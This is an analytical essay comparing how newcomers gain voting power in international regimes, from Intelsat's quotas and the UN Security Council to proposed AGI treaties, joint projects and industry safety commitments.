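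Suppose a founder holds a share *s* of the votes, newcomers together receive a share *n*, and existing members all give up votes in proportion. The founder then has

*s* × (1 − *n*)

In 1964, the United States secured a 61% voting share and a 17% limit on the newcomers' total share. A founder with 61% keeps its majority as long as newcomers hold less than about 18% in total. Under the 17% limit, the US share could never fall below 50.63%, however many newcomers joined.

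### Intelsat's interim terms

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran a global system of communications satellites. The United States was far ahead in the technology and could have built the system alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and sharing the system would do more to achieve that. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States kept the UN and developing countries out of the first talks, partly because it expected them to want one vote per country. The United States negotiated with western European states, Canada, Japan and Australia, and they reached a deal two years after Congress passed the law that started the project.

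The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists quotas for 19 countries. Each country's quota set its share of the costs and its number of votes. The United States had 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. The quotas followed estimates of telephone traffic that included long-distance domestic calls, which favoured the United States because of its calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Forethought gives the US share as 60.1% and its guaranteed minimum as 50.5%, but the agreement's figures work out to 61.0% and 50.63%.

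Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, could join later. Existing quotas shrank to make room, but the newcomers' original quotas could not total more than 17%. More than 20 further governments, including India, Brazil and Indonesia, signed in the first six months and had to share that 17% with everyone who joined after them.

Members took ordinary decisions by a majority of votes cast, so the United States could win these with its own votes if members holding another 8.5 votes attended. Fourteen kinds of decision needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. They included the type of satellite, the budget, the committee's rules of procedure, and the quotas and financial terms of new members. The table shows the votes at the start and what they would have been if newcomers had received their full 17%.

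| | At the start | With newcomers at 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Japan and Australia | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | – | 17.0 |
| Votes needed for the fourteen kinds of decision | 73.5 | 63.1 |

The United States had a veto in both cases, because the others could not reach the threshold without it. At the start it also needed some European support, since it required 12.5 votes beyond its own and Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5. For certain urgent decisions about the first satellites, the requirement fell from 12.5 extra votes to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within 60 days. Those three countries could meet that exactly, while Britain alone was 0.1 short.

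The cap protected the United States much better than it protected the Europeans. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, the United States could in principle get the 12.5 extra votes it needed without any European founder. At 17%, the newcomers could have supplied all 12.5. This assumes that the newcomers had seats on the governing committee, and a seat required a quota of 1.5%, held alone or as a group. In practice the committee took most decisions unanimously, so the formal votes mattered mainly as a threat.

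### What newcomers gained in 1973

The other governments accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. COMSAT News (1969), published by the American company that managed the satellites, explained that the technology was changing too fast for anyone to foresee everything in 1964. Forethought adds that the promise to renegotiate was largely a concession to Europe. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The United States cared most about early choices, such as which type of satellite to build, and was willing to trade later influence for early control.

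The 1964 agreement required the terms that replaced it to be open to every member of the telecommunication union, protect existing investments and let all parties help decide general policy. The committee had to report by January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. Governments aimed to have the new terms in force by January 1970.

They missed that date by three years. Talks began in February 1969, Japan and Australia offered a compromise in 1970, and the new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973. The interim terms stayed in force until then, so delay favoured the United States. The new agreement needed approval from two-thirds of the old members, holding at least two-thirds of the old quotas. The United States held more than half the quotas, so it could have blocked the agreement and kept control. But it still needed other countries to accept ground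 stations on their territory, and breaking its promise would have undermined the goodwill it had created Intelsat to win.

The final text, in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), removed the 17% cap and based each member's share on its use of the satellites. Under the operating agreement that the Government of Malta publishes alongside it, Intelsat recalculated the shares every March from the previous six months' charges, with a minimum of 0.05%. A country whose share of use rose from 1% to 3% could therefore triple its share without the founders' approval, but it also had to pay 3% of the capital.

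On the Board of Governors, which ran the system, no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. The other governors divided any excess equally, which helped small members most. For example, if one of 25 governors were entitled to 50% of the votes, it would give up ten percentage points, and the other 24 would gain about 0.42 points each. That would raise a governor with 1% of the votes to 1.42%, but would make little difference to one with 10%.

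The United States also lost its veto on the Board. A substantive decision could pass with two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or with the agreement of all but three governors, regardless of their voting shares. A member with 40% of the votes could by itself block the first route but not the second. On a board of 25, the other 22 governors could overrule the United States and two allies.

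Newcomers gained the most influence outside the Board. Every state had one vote in the Assembly of Parties, and every state or its telecommunications company had one in the Meeting of Signatories. Both bodies decided matters of substance by a two-thirds vote. The Assembly was mostly limited to making recommendations on general policy, but it also decided on amendments. An approved amendment took effect once it was accepted either by two-thirds of the states, if they also held two-thirds of the shares, or by 85% of the states, whatever their shares. In an organisation of 80 states, 68 could therefore amend the agreement against American wishes, and the United States would be bound by the change unless it left.

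The renegotiation gave later members a fair say in running Intelsat, but they had to wait more than eight years for it. Intelsat had achieved global coverage in 1969 and had chosen its satellites by 1973. By then, most of the decisions that the United States cared about most had been made, and the interim committee's decisions remained valid until the new bodies changed them.

### A similar plan for advanced AI

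In January 2026 the philosopher Will MacAskill proposed an "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Member governments would fund one joint project that would hire companies to develop AGI, and they would ban any other frontier training that the project had not approved.

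The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are important to the production of advanced chips. Votes would follow equity, meaning ownership shares in the project, which MacAskill divides like this:

- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other eight founders together
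- 10% for countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models on their own
- 23% for sale in stages to later members, including companies.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, however the other members voted. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority. These include choosing the developer, setting limits on the AI's values, deploying a model, releasing its trained parameters and amending the treaty.

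The founders together hold 67% of the votes, a third of a percentage point above two-thirds, and everyone else holds 33%, just too little to block. If one founder with an average holding of 1.9% disagreed, the other founders would need outside votes.

But companies and private investors could own shares that carry no votes, and the draft is unclear about whether unsold shares, or those for countries in good standing, would count. The table shows how the votes would divide as more shares are excluded.

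| Shares without votes | United States | Other founders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 15.0% | 33.0% |
| 10 points | 57.8% | 16.7% | 25.6% |
| 22 points | 66.7% | 19.2% | 14.1% |
| 23 points | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| 33 points | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |

If companies buy 10 points, the founders' combined share of the votes rises to 74%, so they can still win if a few of them dissent. If 22 points carry no votes, the United States has 52 of the remaining 78, which is exactly two-thirds.

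The last two rows could describe the project's first day. If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would start with at least 67.5% of the votes and could take major decisions before any later member had bought a share. Sales to other countries would then reduce its voting share to a minimum of 52%. Sales to companies would not reduce it, which gives the United States a reason to prefer companies as buyers. The list of major decisions does not mention the price or timing of share sales, so the United States could apparently decide both alone.

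Excluding an applicant that is willing to invest and follow the rules also counts as a major decision. In most regimes an applicant needs the members' approval, but here it would get in unless two-thirds voted to keep it out. The United States could block any exclusion, because the others hold at most 48% of the votes. If all votes were cast, the nine founders could exclude an applicant only by voting together or by winning votes from non-founders.

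### The founders' second vote

In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also need agreement from at least two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty at the end of the same document requires only two-thirds of the votes.

This difference largely determines how much the plan constrains the United States. Without the condition, the United States could make major decisions alone whenever 22 or more points carried no votes. Even if every share carried a vote, it would need only 14.7 more points, which it could get from later members without any other founder's support. With the condition, it would always need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. Any four founders could block a major decision, even if they held only a few per cent of the equity between them.

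The condition would do less for newcomers. If China bought all 23 points on sale, it would have more equity than Britain, Japan, Germany and the five other allied founders combined, but it would have no vote among the founders. The United States and China together would hold 75% of the votes and still need the support of five more founders. The condition would thus protect the allies against the United States while giving them a privilege that no later member could buy.

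### Reasons for the plan and objections to it

MacAskill gives the United States a majority mainly because he thinks it would accept nothing less. The country leads in AI, and the most likely alternative to an international project is one that Americans control anyway. He also wants a small group that can reach agreement quickly, as Intelsat's founders did. In return, other countries would get some check on American power over a technology that might otherwise let one government dominate the world.

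MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but replies that it may be the only feasible way to stop a single country from making all the decisions. Countries in good standing would also receive profits and access to some AI services, but they would have little influence. The plan divides half of the 10% equally, so if 180 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03% from that half. A seat on the governing board requires more than 1% of the investment. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends, and in a project of that size a seat would cost over $10 billion.

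The plan could also entrench the American lead, and MacAskill presents this as a reason for Washington to join. He argues that other countries would have even less control over AGI, and less of its benefits, if they stayed out and the United States built it alone. The draft treaty also makes the terms temporary, and members would agree on definitive ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. That promise is weaker than the one in 1964, because the draft sets no principles for the new terms and does not specify what happens if members fail to agree. If the old terms continued, the United States could refuse any change it disliked.

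The timing is also less favourable to newcomers than it was with satellites. In 1964 all sides expected the American advantage to fade, which would let the other governments bargain from a stronger position later. AGI might instead increase the advantage of whoever controls it first. Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that the United States may be less willing to give up future influence if it expects to become more dominant.

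The allies might reasonably ask for more than 15%. Intelsat's other founders started with 39%, and the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that advanced chip factories cannot currently replace. MacAskill suggests that allies could threaten to withhold such supplies, and that even a weak threat might work because the plan requires so little of the United States. For the same reason, though, the plan would do little to constrain the United States unless the treaty includes the founders' second vote.

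He proposes two technical safeguards against an American takeover of the project. The leaders of each founding country could shut down the project's data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, so that six of them would have to agree to unlock it. These safeguards could protect the allies even if the United States ignored a vote. The draft treaty leaves out both safeguards as well.

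The plan works best if no rival project exists. The Soviet Union launched a competing satellite system in 1971, but it remained small. China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites, so it has less reason to accept a minority share. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, but he assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder. He calls his support tentative and expects many of the plan's details to be wrong.

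### Buying influence through a company

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies, rather than a new treaty organisation, develop AGI under government regulation. People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in these companies. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", though he would like wider ownership and stronger protection for investors.

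The timing of entry would matter less than in a treaty organisation. A state could buy shares whenever they were for sale, without a vote by existing members or a cut-off date. It would still pay more if it waited until the company had succeeded. The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can get votes | When | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | Member states or their telecommunications companies | On joining | 17% for all newcomers together |
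| Intelsat, 1973 | The same | As their use grows | 40% for any one governor |
| Intelsat for AGI | Countries only | When the project sells shares | 23%, plus perhaps the 10% for countries in good standing |
| Open Global Investment | Anyone able to buy voting shares | Whenever shares are for sale | Perhaps 20% for any one country |

A company's founders can also protect themselves from dilution by holding shares with extra votes. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, which carry one, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The company might sell the other two classes only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and might give the 1,000-vote shares to key parties as founder shares.

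Suppose the founders hold 1,000 of these shares and the public holds a million ordinary ones. Each side has a million votes, although the founders own only 0.1% of the company. If the company sells another million ordinary shares, the founders' share of the votes falls from a half to a third. Extra votes slow dilution but do not stop it, unless the company's charter also limits new shares. Bostrom says that his numbers are illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely.

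Influence would also depend on wealth. Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would probably have even less in a project run by the US government or a privately held American company. Governments, charities and pension funds could buy shares on their behalf. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, of about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. This supports his model over an American national project, but does not show that his model is fairer than an international one.

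Shares would not give foreign investors control over the law. If the company were American, the US government could still stop it from releasing a model. The government can already restrict foreign investors' votes or block them from buying a controlling stake. Bostrom wants Washington to promise not to seize the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. He also suggests placing data centres abroad and giving groups of countries a shared power to switch them off. He concedes that some governments might still prefer an Intelsat for AGI, because it could seem more legitimate and the United States would not tax their share of the profits.

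## Reserved council seats and vetoes

Most states would not accept openly unequal votes in a treaty. Founders can instead give every member one vote in an assembly, but leave the important decisions to a small council where they reserve seats for themselves. A newcomer would then have very little influence despite being a full member.

The UN Security Council has 15 seats and can make decisions that bind all 193 UN members. The General Assembly, where every member has one vote, can only make recommendations on most matters. Five states have permanent seats on the council, and the other 188 compete for ten seats with two-year terms. If they took equal turns, each would serve for two years in every 38, but more than 50 have never served.

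On the Security Council, a reserved seat comes with a veto, though the two don't have to go together. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can block it by voting against. Elected members can block it only if seven of them act together. By Penrose's measure, and ignoring abstentions, a permanent member is decisive in 5.2% of possible votes and an elected member in 0.5%.

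### Seats by name and seats by capability

The UN Charter lists the permanent members by name, and two of the names are out of date. The "Republic of China" is now the government in Taiwan, and the General Assembly voted in 1971 to give China's seat to the government in Beijing. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and Russia took over its seat by notifying the UN in a letter. Neither change required amending the Charter. No state has ever gained or lost a permanent seat because its power changed.

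Amending the UN Charter takes a two-thirds vote of all members and then ratification by two-thirds of them, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The council has been enlarged only once. UN membership grew from 51 at its founding to more than 110 by 1963, mostly through decolonisation, and that year the General Assembly voted to raise the number of elected seats from six to ten. Only one permanent member voted in favour, but all five had ratified the change by 1965. The amendment gave the newer members more elected seats but left the permanent seats unchanged. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan campaigned together for permanent seats in 2005 and failed.

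The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, reserves seats on its Board of Governors for the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials", chiefly uranium. The outgoing Board designates these members each year. If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. The Board currently has 13 designated members, and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22. Each Board member has one vote, most decisions need a simple majority, and nobody has a veto.

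The agency's statute does not define "most advanced". Governments settle the list in private talks, and the Board normally approves it without a vote. Argentina and Brazil, for example, take turns as the designated member for Latin America, more because of diplomacy than because of changes in their reactors.

Rising states have gained seats under this test. At first there were five worldwide seats, held by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. An amendment raised the number to nine in 1973, which helped countries with growing nuclear industries, such as West Germany. When China joined the agency in 1984, 27 years after its founding, members agreed to add a tenth seat so that China could have a reserved seat without displacing another state.

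The test has been much worse at removing states. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 and kept its seat, while South Korea, which has about 26 reactors and exports them, still had to stand for election. The clearest removal came in 1977, when the Board replaced South Africa with Egypt because of apartheid, although South Africa's nuclear industry was far more advanced. Since incumbents rarely lose their seats, rising states depend on the Board growing. Members approved an enlargement to 43 seats in 1999, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect.

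### A council of two

No AI regime is known to have a council with reserved seats, but several draft treaties would create one. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out 15 articles with a commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

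The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). That limit is slightly below what developers used for some leading models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Governments would also move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored buildings and restrict research that could make AI more capable.

All parties belong to a "coalition" governed by an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council sets policy and the budget, approves inspections of suspected sites, and appoints and can dismiss the director-general of a technical body that does the daily work. All the council's "proactive" decisions need consensus, so either government can block them. Each can also veto the technical body's decisions.

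Scher and colleagues compare this council to the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and no vetoes. The council is closer to a UN Security Council with two permanent members and no elected ones. They justify this design by arguing that these two countries lead in AI and that no agreement would work without both. They also want changes to require the agreement of only a few governments, so that the rules can keep up with the technology.

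They expect the council to grow and mention states with "significant power or specific leverage" over AI development. But they deliberately leave its membership to negotiation, and the draft has no procedure for adding a member. Adding one would change the governance structure, so it would presumably require an amendment, which both the United States and China must agree to. A state with leverage would therefore do best to demand a seat before it signs.

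### What a later member could influence

The draft has no article on accession either, although it aims for nearly universal membership. It does not specify who may join, who approves an applicant, or how many ratifications it needs to enter into force. The table shows what a state could do if it joined later without a council seat.

| Matter | What the later member can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
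| Exceptions to the training limit | Ask for one | The director-general, unless the United States or China vetoes it |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations on its territory | Report the run and hand over the code | American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse |
| Which research to restrict | Send a representative to the division that defines it | The technical body, subject to the same vetoes |
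| Inspection of a suspected site | Request one | The United States and China together |
| Buying equipment to make AI chips | Apply | The United States and China together |
| Amendments | Recommend one | The United States and China together |

The research division is the only body in the draft on which every party has a representative. It would decide which work a country's scientists may do, but the draft gives no voting rule for it. The council may invite selected parties to its debates and share sensitive information with them, without giving them a vote.

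Later members would at least not have to pay for decisions they cannot make. Only council members contribute to the regular budget.

The founders would have powers that a later member would lack, even with a seat on the council. The draft gives several powers to the United States and China by name. Their inspectors approve medium-sized training runs, their officials interview researchers, and the technical body must send both governments everything it learns. If Japan joined the council, it could veto a new policy, but it would need an amendment to receive the same information.

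The amendment rule is the harshest part for newcomers. The council must circulate a proposed amendment to all parties and explain it, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the council's members agree. Two governments could therefore rewrite the duties of 150, whereas under the usual rule in treaty law an amendment binds only the states that accept it. The commentary describes amendments as needing "substantial support from the parties", but the article does not require this. A review conference open to everyone meets every three years, but it has no stated power to change anything. A party that disliked an amendment could leave, but only after giving up its large chip clusters.

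States might still join, because staying out would be worse. Only parties may own large clusters of AI chips, and chip sales between them are approved by default, while sales to non-parties are refused by default. Parties may also spy on non-parties' AI work and, as a last resort, attack their data centres if there is credible evidence that those states are trying to build superintelligence. Parties that break the rules face the same threat. So a newcomer would join mainly for the chips and some safety from attack, and its lack of votes might not deter it.

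### Other draft treaties

An earlier version of the same draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, was published alongside a 2025 book on superintelligence and proposes a different council. Five of its 15 seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The other ten members would be elected for two-year terms, with seats spread across the world's regions.

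The five permanent members would have reserved seats but no vetoes. Most decisions need a majority, or eight votes if all 15 members vote, so the ten elected members could outvote them. Appointing a director-general needs two-thirds, or ten votes, so the five would be one vote short of blocking an appointment even if they all opposed it. They also could not prevent a meeting by staying away, because ten members are enough for a quorum.

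Every party also has one vote in a conference that sets overall policy, adopts the budget and elects the ten. An amendment to the main text fails if any party objects, so a state that joined late would have the same veto over amendments as the United States. Within months, the revision replaced this arrangement with a council of two.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) avoids the problem by proposing a treaty with no council. The treaty sets the same limit on training runs, 10²⁴ operations, and any state can sign or accede. It enters into force 60 days after the second ratification, so two small states with no AI industry could bring it into force. The parties meet at least once a year to review the limit, but Miotti does not specify how many votes a change would need.

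Miotti's treaty also requires the parties to negotiate in good faith over an agency that would enforce the treaty and take over adjusting the limit. The parties at that time would decide whether the agency had a council and who sat on it. A state that joined years late could therefore still help design the treaty's main institution, if it joined before those talks ended.

| Draft | Who makes most decisions | Votes needed | How a state joins | Who must accept an amendment |
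|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | All parties, later an agency | Not stated | Open accession | Not stated |
| If Anyone Builds It | A council of 15 and a conference of all parties | Usually a majority in the council | Not stated | Every party |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Both | Not stated | The United States and China |

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews many such proposals. One is Tolga Bilge's blueprint, the Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation. It would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ operations, and would ban everyone, including the laboratory, from going above 2.5 × 10²⁵. A council seat would be worth more under this plan than under a simple ban, because whoever directed the laboratory would control models that no country could build for itself.

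Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes audits large models and can pause their development. When they wrote, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada already had such institutes or similar bodies. This arrangement might suit newcomers better, since setting up a good testing institute costs a government far less than acquiring a frontier developer.

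### Would leading powers join without a veto?

The main argument for vetoes is that powerful states will not join without them. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, smaller countries led by Australia tried to narrow the veto in the UN Charter. Tom Connally, an American senator and delegate, told them they could defeat the veto but would be tearing up the Charter, and he ripped up a copy. The smaller countries gave in. For most decisions, the Charter still improved on the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which had generally required every member of its council to agree.

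A veto may also keep states in the regime. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) argues that a government is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little control over its own affairs. The paper assumes that nobody can remotely switch off another country's chips, so governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations. On that assumption, outvoting the United States or China on a training limit might only lead that country to leave.

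Leading powers can already reject an AI text by refusing to sign it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that the United States and Britain did not sign the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China endorsed a declaration, along with more than 80 other states and organisations. Neither text was binding, so these cases are little evidence of what the United States and China would demand from a treaty with inspectors.

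The Chemical Weapons Convention is better evidence, and it suggests that major powers will join a regime without having a veto. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and none has a veto on the convention's 41-member Executive Council. Any party can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote against it within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues cite this procedure as the model for their own surprise inspections but reverse the rule, so that an inspection goes ahead only if both council members, the United States and China, approve. Either could therefore block any inspection of itself.

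Great powers have accepted intrusive inspections without a veto at least once, under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But they had largely lost interest in chemical weapons by then, and no government demanded a surprise inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The United States and China care far more about AI. They may well refuse to join without a veto over the training limit, but this does not show that they also need a veto over inspections of their own data centres. A veto over inspections would do the most damage, because the agreement depends on detecting violations.

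### Deadlock and a frozen ranking

The Security Council's best-known failing is deadlock. In February 2022, for example, 11 of its 15 members voted for a resolution against Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Russia vetoed it.

If an AI regime's council deadlocked over its limit on training computation, the models allowed under that limit would still become more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after two years a training run at the limit would produce a model that once took nine times as much computation. The council would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady. The draft's research restrictions are meant to slow this trend, but they may not stop it.

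The director-general can lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If every member must approve, and each does so independently with probability 0.8, the change stays in force 64% of the time with two members and 33% with five. The founders therefore have a credible safety reason, as well as a selfish one, for keeping others off the council.

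The second objection is that vetoes and named seats preserve the ranking of powers from the time they were assigned. France and Britain have permanent seats on the UN Security Council and India does not, because the founders chose the five permanent members in 1945. The two-member council could become outdated faster. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest competitor would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. The agreement they propose would prevent this by banning the necessary training. The ban serves the treaty's purpose, but it also means no third country could legally catch up and claim a seat on that basis.

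### Would a capability test solve both problems?

An AI council could copy the International Atomic Energy Agency and reserve seats for the members "most advanced in AI". The first two seats would probably go easily to the United States and China. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and few people would rank any other country above either of them. Members would argue over the third seat and those after it.

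Which country gets a reserved seat would depend on what the rules measure. A seat based on the best models might go to the country with the strongest remaining developer. If it were based on the supply chain, Taiwan would have a strong claim because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and so would the Netherlands because it makes the machines used to produce them. The International Atomic Energy Agency faced a similar choice and counted uranium production as well as technology. Counting the supply chain would give Taiwan and the Netherlands a reason to join, although China would presumably object to a seat for Taiwan.

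Model quality is also hard to measure. Scholefield and colleagues observe that small changes in a question's wording can substantially alter a model's score, and that training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A ranking could go out of date between two annual meetings. Finke notes that a company has built a frontier data centre in about four months, so a country that obtained enough chips might roughly catch up with the leaders within a year.

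If the regime exists to limit AI, reserving seats for the most capable states rewards the behaviour the treaty is meant to prevent. Governments would have a reason to train the largest models they could before joining, and existing members could not improve their position without breaking the rules.

The council could avoid this by counting something that the treaty permits and inspectors already check. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this for 16 of its council's 41 seats, which as a rule go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions, according to published data. An AI council could use the number of chips in monitored data centres, which parties to the November 2025 draft would have to report at least every 90 days. A country could then earn a seat by building data centres that run existing models. But under that draft the United States and China could jointly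 cap AI chip production, and each could veto sales of chipmaking equipment, so they would still have considerable control over who qualified.

Even a perfect measure would only determine who sits on the council. If every seat carried a veto, each rising state that joined would make deadlock more likely. If the council instead grew to five members and needed four votes, an emergency change would survive 74% of the time, assuming the same 0.8 probability for each member, compared with 64% for two members with vetoes. But the United States and China would each have to accept that the other four members could outvote it.

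## When AI companies are the members

None of the treaty councils proposed so far would give a company a vote. But companies have their own regimes, which a developer can join in three ways.

| Route | Example | Who decides on entry | The developer's say in later rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Frontier Model Forum | The Forum, which existing members oversee | A representative on the board |
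| Signature | Seoul commitments, EU code of practice | The developer | Comments at most |
| Legal threshold | EU AI Act | Nobody, since training a large enough model triggers the duties | Lobbying |

### Joining the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for safety research and sharing information about risks, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined ten months later. The Forum asks applicants for evidence that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a record of taking safety seriously, and a willingness to contribute to the Forum's work (Frontier Model Forum, *Membership*).

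A developer can pass the capability test while trailing the leaders by less than a year. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The founders started with a narrower definition, which required a model to exceed the most advanced existing ones. The best Chinese open-weight models, which trail by some months, would probably meet the current test. The safety criterion leaves more room for judgment, which makes it easier to use as a reason to refuse a competitor.

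Representatives of the member companies sit on the Forum's operating board, and members' fees pay for its work. The Forum's account of its governance gives no voting rule, so an applicant cannot tell whether a single member could block its admission. If the six companies have equal votes, the four founders still hold two-thirds of them. That matters less than it would in a treaty organisation, because the Forum mostly produces research and guidance.

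### Signing a code late or in part

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework stating the level of risk it would not accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each company sets its own level. Four more companies signed after the first sixteen, including the chip designer Nvidia and the Chinese developer MiniMax. They accepted the text as it stood, but they lost little by missing the drafting because they could write their own frameworks.

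The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, and about twelve of the twenty companies had published one by March. The commitments did not create a body to revise the text or press the remaining companies to publish.

Standard-setting among the largest American developers has since moved to a smaller group. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, along with OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive, signed an accord with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method. The six companies will presumably work these out themselves. All six had signed the Seoul commitments,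 but most of the other signatories, including every Chinese one, are outside this group.

The EU's code of practice is tied to a law, so refusing to sign has consequences. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a few weeks after the code came out. Meta refused to sign any of the code, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act, and xAI must do the same for the chapters it didn't sign. Early signatories also got a year in which the Commission would treat them as acting in good faith even if they hadn't fully complied. A developer that signs now gets no such year, because the Commission's power to fine began in August 2026.

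The European Commission's AI Office organises reviews of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can comment, as hundreds of other organisations did on the first version, but signatories do not control the next one. A developer that signs in 2027 will therefore have about as much formal say over a revision as OpenAI or Google, though the earlier signatories will know the officials and the text much better.

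### Crossing a legal threshold

The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission and meet extra duties on testing, security and incident reporting. The Commission can change this threshold, subject to objections from the European Parliament and the member states.

A threshold based on computation can miss the newcomers that matter most. DeepSeek's V3, the base for the model that made the company famous in January 2025, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a third of the EU's threshold. California's frontier AI law applies from 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude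 models released that year, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations. California's threshold may therefore miss models from one of the companies it was meant to cover.

### The proposal for agreed limits

OpenAI wants a threshold based on capability instead. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits. They would not pass the first limit until the ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

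Pachocki mainly uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

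On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*: there should be evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people, and passing each limit should require proof of adequate safeguards. They wrote that how far AI should go is a question "that society must answer", but they did not name a body to answer it, a voting rule, or a way for another lab to join. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says that enforcement and the role of governments are also unresolved, and that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures.

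Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. He read the proposal as one that labs could adopt individually. If they did, there would be no vote, and the first lab to publish a credible number might set it for everyone.

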